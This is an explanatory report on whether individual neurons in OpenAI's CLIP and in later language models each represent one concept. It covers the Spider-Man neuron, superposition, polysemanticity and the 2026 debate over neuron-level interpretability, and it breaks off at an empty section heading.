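# Do CLIP's neurons each stand for one concept? The Spider-Man neuron and later decompositions

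## CLIP, the Spider-Man neuron and what it means for a neuron to have one meaning

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI announced in January 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a piece of text, and training makes the two lists similar when the text is the image's caption. In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some single units, or neurons, of the image network respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and written words alike. The best known responds to Spider-Man. If every neuron stood for one such subject, a person could label the network neuron by neuron. Whether CLIP's neurons are like that depends partly on experimental results and partly on how one defines "one meaning" and "neuron".

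### How CLIP works

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried predicting each image's caption word for word, but this was slow, so they switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption.

Each network, or encoder, ends in a linear map into a shared space, so images and texts become vectors with the same number of entries. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A training batch holds 32,768 image-text pairs, and comparing every image with every text gives a table of over a billion similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal.

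For each image, a softmax (a function that turns scores into probabilities) converts the scaled similarities into a probability for every caption in the batch. The image's loss is the negative logarithm of the correct caption's probability. Each caption gets a loss in the same way, from its probabilities over the images, and the total loss is the average of the image and caption losses. Lowering it raises the similarity of true pairs and reduces the similarity of false pairs, which is why the loss is called "contrastive".

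A matcher of this kind can also classify images. Radford and colleagues put each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", ran the result through the text encoder, and chose the class whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. The best CLIP model got 76.2% right on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into classes. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet examples, even though CLIP used none of those examples.

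This procedure rewards the image encoder for anything that helps match an image to its caption. A film still, a comic panel and a poster with Spider-Man's name on it tend to have captions with words in common, so a neuron that responds to all three could help, though training doesn't specifically require one. Goh and colleagues gave roughly this explanation, suggesting that abstract image features may simply result from aligning images with text.

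### Neuron 244

Radford and colleagues trained five ResNet image encoders, which slide small filters across the image, and three vision transformers, which cut it into patches. Goh and colleagues mainly studied RN50x4, a mid-sized ResNet. The Spider-Man neuron is number 244 in that model's penultimate layer, the last convolutional layer before the network pools everything into one vector. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across it in the dataset examples, the images from a large collection that make a neuron fire most strongly.

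The neuron's activation, the number it outputs, is high for photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of the character, spider-themed icons, and images of the word "spider". The neuron is in CLIP's image encoder, so it receives the word as pixels and never receives a caption. Goh and colleagues also describe responses to heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man films and comics.

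This list is slightly awkward for the view that the neuron stands for one concept, because a spider and a man in a red and blue suit share little besides a name and an emblem. When OpenAI announced the result, it described such a cluster as ideas around one high-level theme. That seems fair, though a theme is looser than a concept.

By comparison, neuron 483 in InceptionV1, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet, is an ordinary person detector. It responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

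Goh and colleagues took their comparison from neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to find the source of their seizures. One unit in the hippocampus fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the letters "Halle Berry". It also fired for pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for pictures of Catwoman that showed someone else. Neuron 244 is less selective than this unit, since it fires for spiders as well as Spider-Man.

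Units like this were rare. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different views of a particular person, building, animal or object. Only eight of the 132 responded selectively to an individual and also to the written name.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each cell codes for one person. Eight of their 51 consistent units responded to two individuals, or to an individual and an object, although in six of those eight the recording could not separate one cell from its neighbours. They also argued that, in a session of about half an hour with about 90 pictures, they would have been unlikely to find a picture that drove a given cell if the cell responded to nothing else. According to a later review, *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the famous Jennifer Aniston unit also responded to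 Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, which supports their argument.

CLIP is easier to study in this respect, because a researcher can show it millions of images. It is less clear how far the analogy holds. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) note that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, has come to doubt that line of work. Feucht also finds the comparison a little odd, because CLIP has to map images to high-level meanings to succeed at its training task.

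### What the top images can hide

Most claims about a neuron begin with the dataset examples that activate it most strongly. A facet is one of the distinct kinds of input a neuron responds to. When the examples show several kinds of image, these may be facets of one concept. Goh and colleagues mention a grocery-store detector that fires for both the outsides and the insides of shops. Photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name are also facets. A neuron with many facets can still be monosemantic, which means that it responds to only one concept.

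Weaker associations are harder to spot. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a neuron in a human hippocampus that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and less strongly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A list of the neuron's strongest activations would have Winfrey at the top and might leave out Goldberg, while a sample from the middle of the range might suggest that the neuron represents both women. In CLIP, weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so the strongest activations show only a small part of what a neuron does.

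A polysemantic neuron responds to two or more unrelated concepts. The standard example is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described in *Feature Visualization* as a strange mixture of two types of animal face with car bodies. They found it using feature visualization, which starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise it. One run usually produces one image, which may show only one of the things the neuron responds to, so they generated several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For unit 55, the images included cats, foxes and cars.

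Images optimized to activate unit 55 show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) concludes from these images that the neuron isn't just detecting a visual detail that cats and cars share, such as a likeness between eyes and headlights. An optimized image contains what raised the activation, so the images for a neuron that detected a shared detail should show that detail.

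This is good evidence against a shared low-level feature, and unlike a ranking of photographs, it is causal. It is weaker evidence of how often each kind of input activates the neuron in practice, because the images are built to maximize its activation. The diversity term can also add irrelevant details; the 2017 article gives eyes as an example.

Visualization also can't settle whether a neuron has one meaning, because that depends on which things people think belong together. InceptionV1 has another neuron that detects dog heads in any pose. Olah and colleagues traced its wiring and found that it combines separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads in earlier layers, so it too fires for one thing or another. People call it monosemantic, and unit 55 polysemantic, because they are sure that two views of a dog belong together and that cats and cars do not. Spiders and Spider-Man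 fall somewhere in between. So do some of the mixed neurons that Goh and colleagues found in CLIP, both in a hand-checked sample of 50 and elsewhere, whose concepts share little beyond a spelling.

### Why a network might mix concepts

Olah and colleagues found that one layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which looks for windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal goes instead to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, confusion between the two is a poor explanation for the mixing. They called this superposition. The hypothesis is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread over many neurons.

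For example, two neurons could represent three concepts if a cat adds (0.5, 0.87) to their activations, a car adds (0.5, −0.87) and a violin adds (−1, 0). These directions are 120 degrees apart. A later layer could read out a concept by taking the dot product of the two activations with that concept's direction, then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| In the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat, car, violin before ReLU | After ReLU |
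|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neuron 1 responds equally to cats and cars, so taken alone it is polysemantic. The values of −0.5 are interference, traces of one concept in the readout of another, and the ReLU removes them as long as one concept appears at a time. With a cat and a car together, each comes out at half strength. With all three, the signal vanishes. If each concept turned up independently in one image out of a hundred, only about one in a hundred of the images that contain any of them would contain more than one, and the arrangement would be a bargain. (The example lets neurons go below zero. Neurons that end in a ReLU cannot, so they have less room.)

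*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. The networks compressed a list of made-up features into fewer numbers and were trained to reconstruct the list. The loss reflects both the benefit of representing a feature and the interference it causes. In the example above, with equally important concepts, leaving one out adds 1 to the loss. Keeping all three at full length adds 6 × 0.5² = 1.5 in a purely linear network, so leaving one out gives the lower loss. With a ReLU at the output, negative interference adds nothing when only one concept is present, and keeping all three gives the lower loss.

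Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

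OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise when a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the model's activations encoded this information as a direction or some more complicated shape. Researchers later trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP to recover such directions.

But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give an example with a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each predicting a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for either of two features, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition. Their argument is about language models trained with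 a cross-entropy loss. CLIP's contrastive loss is also a cross-entropy, so something similar could happen there, but this would have to be tested separately.

Simple rotation can also make one neuron respond to several concepts, and is one of three routes to this described in the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. If two neurons store two concepts as the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the concepts don't interfere because the directions are at right angles, yet the first neuron responds equally to both.

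### Which units count as neurons

In a ResNet such as RN50x4, "neuron" usually means a channel: one filter that slides over the image and produces a grid of values, one for each position. Neuron 244 is such a filter. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position in the grid.

A vision transformer, by contrast, keeps a running vector for each patch of the image, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Attention heads copy information between patches. MLP layers alternate with the attention layers and process each patch separately. They expand the patch's vector into a wide row of units, apply a non-linearity to each unit, and project the result back into the stream. These units are the transformer's neurons.

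Some studies also use "neuron" for single coordinates of a layer's output, including coordinates of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues advise against this. If you multiply the stream by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that follow, the network computes the same thing with different coordinates. A non-linearity that acts on each unit separately removes that freedom, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with units. Without one, there is no reason to expect a coordinate to mean anything in particular. A residual stream coordinate that responds to six unrelated things is therefore roughly what one should expect, and it is very little evidence about neuron 244.

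## What the 2021 paper found beyond each neuron's main concept

Neuron 244 is famous, but it is one of 2,560 neurons in its layer and may not be typical. So Goh and colleagues checked 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer by hand. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable and nine (18%) polysemantic with interpretable facets, and could not make sense of the other three (6%).

These percentages are uncertain because the sample was only 50 neurons. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the 76%. For the share of polysemantic neurons, nine of the 50, the interval is about 10% to 31% (by Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small counts than the textbook one). That is about 250 to 790 neurons in a layer of 2,560. The intervals cover only chance in which neurons were sampled, and a stricter judge might also have sorted some of the 50 differently.

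A neuron can be interpretable without being monosemantic. Goh and colleagues surveyed the layer using feature visualizations, the dataset examples that activated each neuron most, and the English words that activated it most when written out as images. All three show what activates a neuron most strongly. At weaker activations, a Barack Obama neuron also fires for Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron fires for pictures of breakfast.

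### Below the top images

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the paper, made conditional probability plots for a few neurons to see what they respond to across their whole range of activations. The method divides the range between a neuron's lowest and highest activation into buckets of equal width and draws the same number of images from each. Filling the extreme buckets requires running millions of images through the network. A labeller who cannot see the activations then chooses categories and sorts the images into them. The plot shows the share of each category at each level of activation, measured in standard deviations from zero. Activations are recorded before the ReLU, so they can be negative.

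These plots measure precision, not recall. They show that nearly every image above some activation level is of Donald Trump, but not how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses. Any missed pictures would have activations near zero, as would a vast number of unrelated images, so a small sample from that range would contain hardly any pictures of Trump.

Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They labelled about 650 images for it, and more than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations related to him. The neuron fires more weakly for people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Goh and colleagues also searched for photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone and compared the neuron's median activation for each person. The median roughly increased with how closely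 one would associate the person with Trump.

The four labelled images that concerned black and gay rights all had strongly negative values. Because four images is a small sample, the researchers also took the top ten search results for "black rights" and for "gay rights", without looking at the activations first. These images had activations roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero, with rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. at −4 or lower. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so later layers get the same signal from this neuron for a rainbow flag as for any other picture that fails to activate it. This is a reason not to call the negative values a second, opposite meaning.

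Strong and medium activations differ more clearly in a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". (The paper calls it the East Africa neuron, although Ghana is in West Africa.) Across more than 400 labelled images, flags, country names, maps and other national associations produced the strongest activations, while medium activations came mostly from content about ethnicity. Goh and colleagues suggest that every picture of a person contains weak evidence about region, whereas a flag is rare but strong evidence. Someone who saw only the top images would label this a country neuron and miss that it responds to ethnicity most of the time.

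Equal buckets make it easy to forget how rare strong activations are. The paper describes the tails as roughly exponential. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one image in 1,000 exceeds 10 standard deviations and that the share falls tenfold with every further 10. Ten million images then give:

| Activation, in standard deviations | Images | Share of summed activation above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 9,000 | 83% |
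| 20 to 30 | 900 | 15% |
| Over 30 | 100 | 2% |

A researcher who looks at the top 100 images sees only those in the last row. If half the images in the first row showed a second subject, that subject would appear in 4,500 of the 10,000 images but might not appear in any of the top 100. An image that activates the neuron strongly presumably matters more than one that activates it weakly, but the last column roughly accounts for this, and the first row still contributes the most.

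### What CLIP uses a neuron for

Whether a weak response counts as a further meaning depends partly on whether the network uses it. This is fairly easy to check in CLIP's last convolutional layer, because its neurons feed almost directly into the comparison with the caption. If we ignore where things are in the picture, the score for an image and caption is approximately xᵀWt / (‖x‖ ‖t‖), where x is the vector of neuron activations, t is the text vector and W is a fixed matrix. For a given caption, Wt contains one weight per neuron, which sets how much that neuron's activation counts toward the caption's score.

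Goh and colleagues worked out these weights for captions such as "I feel jealous". English has far more words for emotions than the image encoder has emotion neurons, and CLIP represents the rest by combining neurons. For example, jealous is roughly success plus grumpy, and bored is relaxed plus grumpy. Neurons for other subjects also contribute. One that mainly responds to jail helps represent "persecuted", and one that responds most strongly to question marks helps represent "curious". Because the formula is an approximation, the researchers also tested the top neuron in each emotion combination they show. They confirmed that raising its activation on a blank image increased the score for the emotion word.

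A neuron can have a secondary role of this kind without being polysemantic in the usual sense. The jail neuron could fire only for jails and still be useful for several captions, since a picture of a jail cell is some evidence that a caption about persecution fits.

The link between facets also lets written words mislead a classifier. One neuron responds to waste containers, to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage" and, for no obvious reason, to necklaces. Goh and colleagues wrote "trash" in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7.59% of the pixels on average. A classifier built on CLIP's features then mislabelled 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers. With "meow", it mislabelled 46.5% as Siamese cats. This is good evidence that CLIP treats a written word much like the object it names. It is weaker evidence about the waste-container neuron, because the experiment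 changed only the photographs, not the neuron itself, and the word may well activate many other neurons.

### Conjoined neurons

The mixtures in CLIP's polysemantic neurons often look less random than the pairing of waste containers and necklaces. Goh and colleagues mention a neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip, another for Christmas and "ass", and another for actors and velociraptors. They call such neurons conjoined, meaning that the concepts overlap superficially in one facet, such as spelling, and the neuron generalizes from there in several directions.

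CLIP's neuron for "-ing" makes a link through spelling more plausible. It seems to fire roughly according to how many single-letter changes separate a piece of text from "-ing". By the same measure, "actor" is only two changes from "raptor".

The paper doesn't rule out that the links are coincidences. Each concept has many facets, so some pairs will overlap by chance. A fair test would draw pairs of concepts at random and count how often they share as many letters as the pairs in polysemantic neurons do.

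If the links are real, the neurons may be left over from early training, when the network could not yet distinguish the two words, or the network may still confuse them in some cases, such as very large lettering. Goh and colleagues also suggest that conjoined neurons might let the network pack concepts together more efficiently, as in the superposition hypothesis. Saved copies of the network from early in training could help test the first explanation. If it is right, the neuron should confuse the words before it responds to photographs of the things they name.

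Neuron 244 may also be conjoined, but Goh and colleagues don't include it among their examples, so the following analysis is this report's own. Spiders and Spider-Man share a word, as Philip and the Philippines do, but they also share webs and an emblem. However, two things can be connected by more than spelling and still be different concepts. The Philippines are named after Philip II of Spain, but a king and a country are not the same concept.

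The Spider-Man neuron is probably best described as covering one topic and two concepts, spiders and Spider-Man. This fits how Goh and colleagues think of CLIP's neurons in general, as a visual version of topic features, which respond to things that people tend to write about in similar ways. One could test the description by showing CLIP plain photographs of tarantulas, and pictures of Spider-Man with the emblem, webs and any lettering painted out. If both still activated the neuron strongly, shared visual details could not fully explain why it responds to both, and "two concepts" would look right.

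### Cammarata's re-reading

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, including himself, had misread the best-known evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. He thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to respond to related things as well during training. For example, one language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

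He traces the idea to a "forgotten subsection" of the 2021 CLIP paper, and the passage on conjoined neurons fits that description. On this view, the Philip neuron first responded to one of its words and later came to respond to others with similar spelling. That is a reasonable guess about CLIP, but the supporting experiments used other models.

The main one is InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata says superposition was the wrong explanation for its messy last layer, and blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools for studying it. When he used later architectural improvements but kept the model size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while the large ones had neurons for specific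 cars. If a shortage of neurons forces networks to mix unrelated concepts, the small versions should have had many neurons that did so.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), an account of Cammarata's essay for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, describes a harsher test. Cammarata cut InceptionV1's layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable but broader. One neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

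This is decent evidence against superposition in that layer, but it may not apply to other layers. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, superposition depended on features usually being absent. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so the superposition hypothesis doesn't clearly predict superposition there. The 300-fold range of sizes is a better test because it includes rarer things, such as particular cars.

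According to 高, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had argued that the whiskers and fur in optimized images ruled out a shape shared by cats and cars. Cammarata's explanation is that ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that an optimizer maximizing the neuron's activation adds animal details the neuron doesn't detect. The fireboat supports his view because it has neither whiskers nor headlights. Comparing how strongly bare V shapes, cats and cars activate the neuron would settle the question.

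The original example of superposition was a circuit in which a car signal spread into dog neurons. If the network were storing the car signal there, one would expect a later neuron to read it back out, but Cammarata now says that none does. He adds that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera.

Recursive generalization could be too flexible an explanation, because enough steps can link almost any mixture of concepts. 高 gives the example of a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and spreads to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. The explanation is informative only if the steps appear in order as the network trains. Cammarata says he has watched neurons develop this way, including the least legible ones he could find in a retrained InceptionV1. Of all the evidence in his case, this observation most deserves replication.

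Even if he is right, a neuron that responds to flowers and broccoli still responds to two things. His theory is about why they share a neuron, and he considers that question more important than the exact count.

### Evidence from language models

The other 2026 evidence concerns language models, not CLIP. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one job when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one main job each. The 90% isn't comparable to the 76% from CLIP, where the ReLU removes the negative side and the researchers counted whole neurons. Cammarata also notes that the figure depends on how far into the weak activations one looks.

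*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study, is more careful about this. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which other components drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest.

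Tigges and colleagues found that the neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so "weak" here means anything between those percentiles. In the invented example above, even the "medium" images in the table are in the top 0.1%. The ethnicity images that activate CLIP's Ghana neuron could easily fall within the range that Tigges and colleagues consider important.

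They also wrote descriptions of neurons, which a second model could use to tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. A neuron with a rare second meaning could pass this test fairly easily, because a description of its main meaning would usually be enough. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One of their examples is a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode, which looks a lot like a conjoined neuron because the two words share an ending.

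In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, the password-cracking program, and when it is John the evangelist. This neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though it adds the same word in both cases. The equivalent check for CLIP's Philip neuron would be whether its weights favour captions about the Philippines, captions about Philadelphia, or both.

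Researchers had returned to studying neurons before Goodfire did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing a language model's computation takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. But a computation can involve few neurons even if each has several meanings.

Some critics think Cammarata claims too much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings are understood, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton could be right even if each neuron stands for one concept, since one can understand every part of a machine separately and still not know how the machine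 works.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested sparsity on 23 open language models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model that Goodfire tested needed 12% of its active neurons once the count included the expert that is always on. These results make it harder to argue that large models are simple to read, but they don't show that individual neurons are polysemantic. inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% figure.

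Superposition may also occur in some parts of a network but not others. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in a typical transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this also holds for CLIP's vision transformers, their MLP neurons could have little superposition while the residual stream they write to has a lot.

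## Describing CLIP's attention heads and neurons in words

Goh and colleagues named neurons mainly by the images that activate them. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) instead examines what each part of the network adds to the final image vector. CLIP's text vectors lie in the same space, so researchers can compare any piece of the image vector with a sentence. Their first paper does this for attention heads and their second for neurons. Both papers study CLIP's vision transformers, so neither covers neuron 244, which is in a ResNet.

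### The image vector as a sum

Besides the vectors for its patches, a CLIP vision transformer keeps one extra vector, called the class token. Attention heads copy information from the patches into it, and a final matrix P maps it into the space shared with text. The finished class token is its starting value plus everything the layers added to it. Leaving aside a normalization step,

image vector = P · start + Σ P · (attention outputs) + Σ P · (MLP outputs)

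A component's direct effect is its term in this sum. The attention terms can be split further by head and image patch. A head multiplies each patch's vector z by a fixed matrix W, weights the result by the class token's attention a to that patch, and sums the weighted results. One patch therefore contributes a · PWz through one head. Adding these terms over patches gives the head's contribution, and adding them over heads gives the patch's.

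The patch contributions show which parts of a picture support its match with a caption in CLIP. Maps made from these contributions correctly classified 75.2% of pixels as object or background in 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method that Gandelsman and colleagues tried.

To see which terms matter, they used mean-ablation, which replaces a term with its average over many images. This removes the part of the term that varies between images and keeps the part that is the same for all of them. ImageNet accuracy changed little when they replaced all the attention layers except the last four, but fell drastically when they replaced those four as well. Replacing every MLP term at once lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points in the three models they tested. In ViT-L-14, it fell from 75.25% to 74.12%.

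The direct effects of the MLP layers are therefore nearly constant, so measuring only direct effects will miss the neurons, which are in those layers. The neurons may still matter a great deal. A neuron that fires on a picture of a wheel writes to the vector of that patch, and a later head can copy the information into the class token. In the sum above, this contribution counts as the head's rather than the neuron's.

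### TextSpan and the roles of heads

To label a head, Gandelsman and colleagues collected its outputs for many images and looked for sentences that account for how the outputs vary. Their algorithm, TextSpan, works as follows:

1. Take the dot product of every candidate sentence's vector with every output of the head.
2. Choose the sentence whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Subtract that sentence's direction from all the outputs and all the other candidates, so that the next choice has to account for something new.
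4. Repeat until the list is long enough.

ChatGPT wrote the 3,498 candidate sentences. The table shows the first entries in the lists for five of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L-14.

| Layer and head | First descriptions (shortened) | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| 22, head 1 | semicircular arch; isosceles triangle; oval | shape |
| 23, head 10 | six subjects; four people; the number 3 | counting |
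| 21, head 11 | Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro | location |
| 22, head 7 | winter wonderland; springtime blooms; autumn leaves | season |
| 21, head 3 | timekeeping mechanism; Canadian lakes; Andorra | unclear |

If a head has a role, that role usually covers a property, such as shape, rather than a single concept, such as triangles. So it would be odd to call the shape head polysemantic because it responds to both arches and ovals. For heads like the last one, Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that the head may have no coherent role, the candidate descriptions may not include the right one, or the head may only make sense together with others.

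These roles are partly subjective. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out that TextSpan doesn't name a concept, so someone still has to read the list and decide what its descriptions have in common. The paper adds a score for how well a head's descriptions fit its label. The set of candidate descriptions was also skewed, because the researchers asked ChatGPT for more sentences of kinds they had already noticed, such as colours and letters. A head that responds partly to colour then has more colour sentences to fill its list.

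With 60 sentences per head and every other term mean-ablated, the model still got 72.77% on ImageNet. But *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rank of each head's matrix in this architecture as 64, so a head can write in only 64 independent directions, and almost any 60 of them would recover most of its output. ChatGPT's sentences also gave higher accuracy than random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60, which is more informative than the 72.77% result.

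Gentile and colleagues also object that TextSpan depends on the images it is given and describes only whole heads. They split each head's weight matrix into its main directions, without using any images, and described each direction in words. For head 7 in layer 22, they described the strongest direction as "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". This fits TextSpan's list of seasons well, and the agreement is reassuring because TextSpan uses activations while their method uses only weights.

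The best evidence for the roles comes from removing heads. The Waterbirds dataset puts photographs of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds, and CLIP tends to classify the birds by background. Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the heads they had labelled as responding to location. In ViT-L-14, accuracy on land birds over water, the worst group, rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Accuracy on water birds over land rose from 66.2% to 77.8%, while accuracy on water birds over water fell by only a point. Ablating ten random heads also raised worst-group accuracy, to 57.7% in the best of five tries, so perhaps 10 of the 25 points have little to do with location. The worst-group gain was smaller in the other two models, 12 points in ViT-B-16 and 6 in ViT-H-14.

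*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extends this approach to other vision transformers but still does not describe individual neurons.

### The second-order effect of a neuron

Removing a neuron and seeing what changes measures its indirect effect, meaning its effect along every path to the output. In CLIP this shows little, because many neurons encode the same concept and later layers can make up for the missing one. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt's second paper, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), instead measures only the effect that travels from the neuron through one later attention head and straight to the output.

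Suppose a neuron has activation p on some patch. It adds p · w to that patch's vector, where w is a fixed vector of weights. A later head multiplies this by its matrix W and by the attention a, and adds the result to the class token, which P maps into the shared space. The total over all patches and all later heads is

second-order effect = Σ over heads [ (Σ over patches p · a) · PWw ]

The image affects only the attention-weighted activation in round brackets. The vector PWw is the same for every image. If the neuron's activation is 2 on a patch showing a hull and 0.5 on a patch showing the sea, and a head gives these patches attention of 0.3 and 0.1, then the neuron adds 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.65 times its fixed vector for that head.

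Each head has its own fixed vector, so a neuron's total effect could point in different directions for different images. Gandelsman and colleagues found that one direction per neuron was usually a good approximation. They mainly studied OpenAI's ViT-B-32, which has 12 layers. The second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, just before or among the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron had a significant effect on under 2% of images, and mean-ablating it on the rest didn't change accuracy much. The pattern was similar in the larger ViT-L-14, but ablation reduced accuracy less and the effects were spread over more layers.

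They compared the two kinds of effect for all the neurons in layer 9:

| | Second-order effects | Indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy after mean-ablation | 29.6% | 52.3% |
| Variance explained by one direction | 48.2% | 11.0% |

In the first row, the 52.3% comes from ablating the neurons themselves. The later layers then ran on the altered input and could compensate, so this figure is the better estimate of how CLIP would do without layer 9's image-specific signals. For the 29.6%, the researchers ablated the second-order effects, which changed only those terms in the final sum. That figure reflects how much of the final vector passes along this path.

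The 48.2% in the second row is far better than 11.0%, but it leaves more than half the variance unexplained. Replacing each neuron's effect with its one-direction approximation still barely reduced accuracy, so the unexplained part must matter little for classifying ImageNet photographs, though it might matter for other tasks. Gandelsman and colleagues calculated each direction from the images with the largest effects, so it mainly describes strong responses. Weaker responses can be quite different, as they were for CLIP's Ghana neuron.

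"Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP" states two limits of its method. The method ignores how a neuron changes where later heads attend and how neurons affect one another. For example, a neuron that writes toward "dog" might not fire when another neuron writes toward "frog".

### Turning a direction into texts

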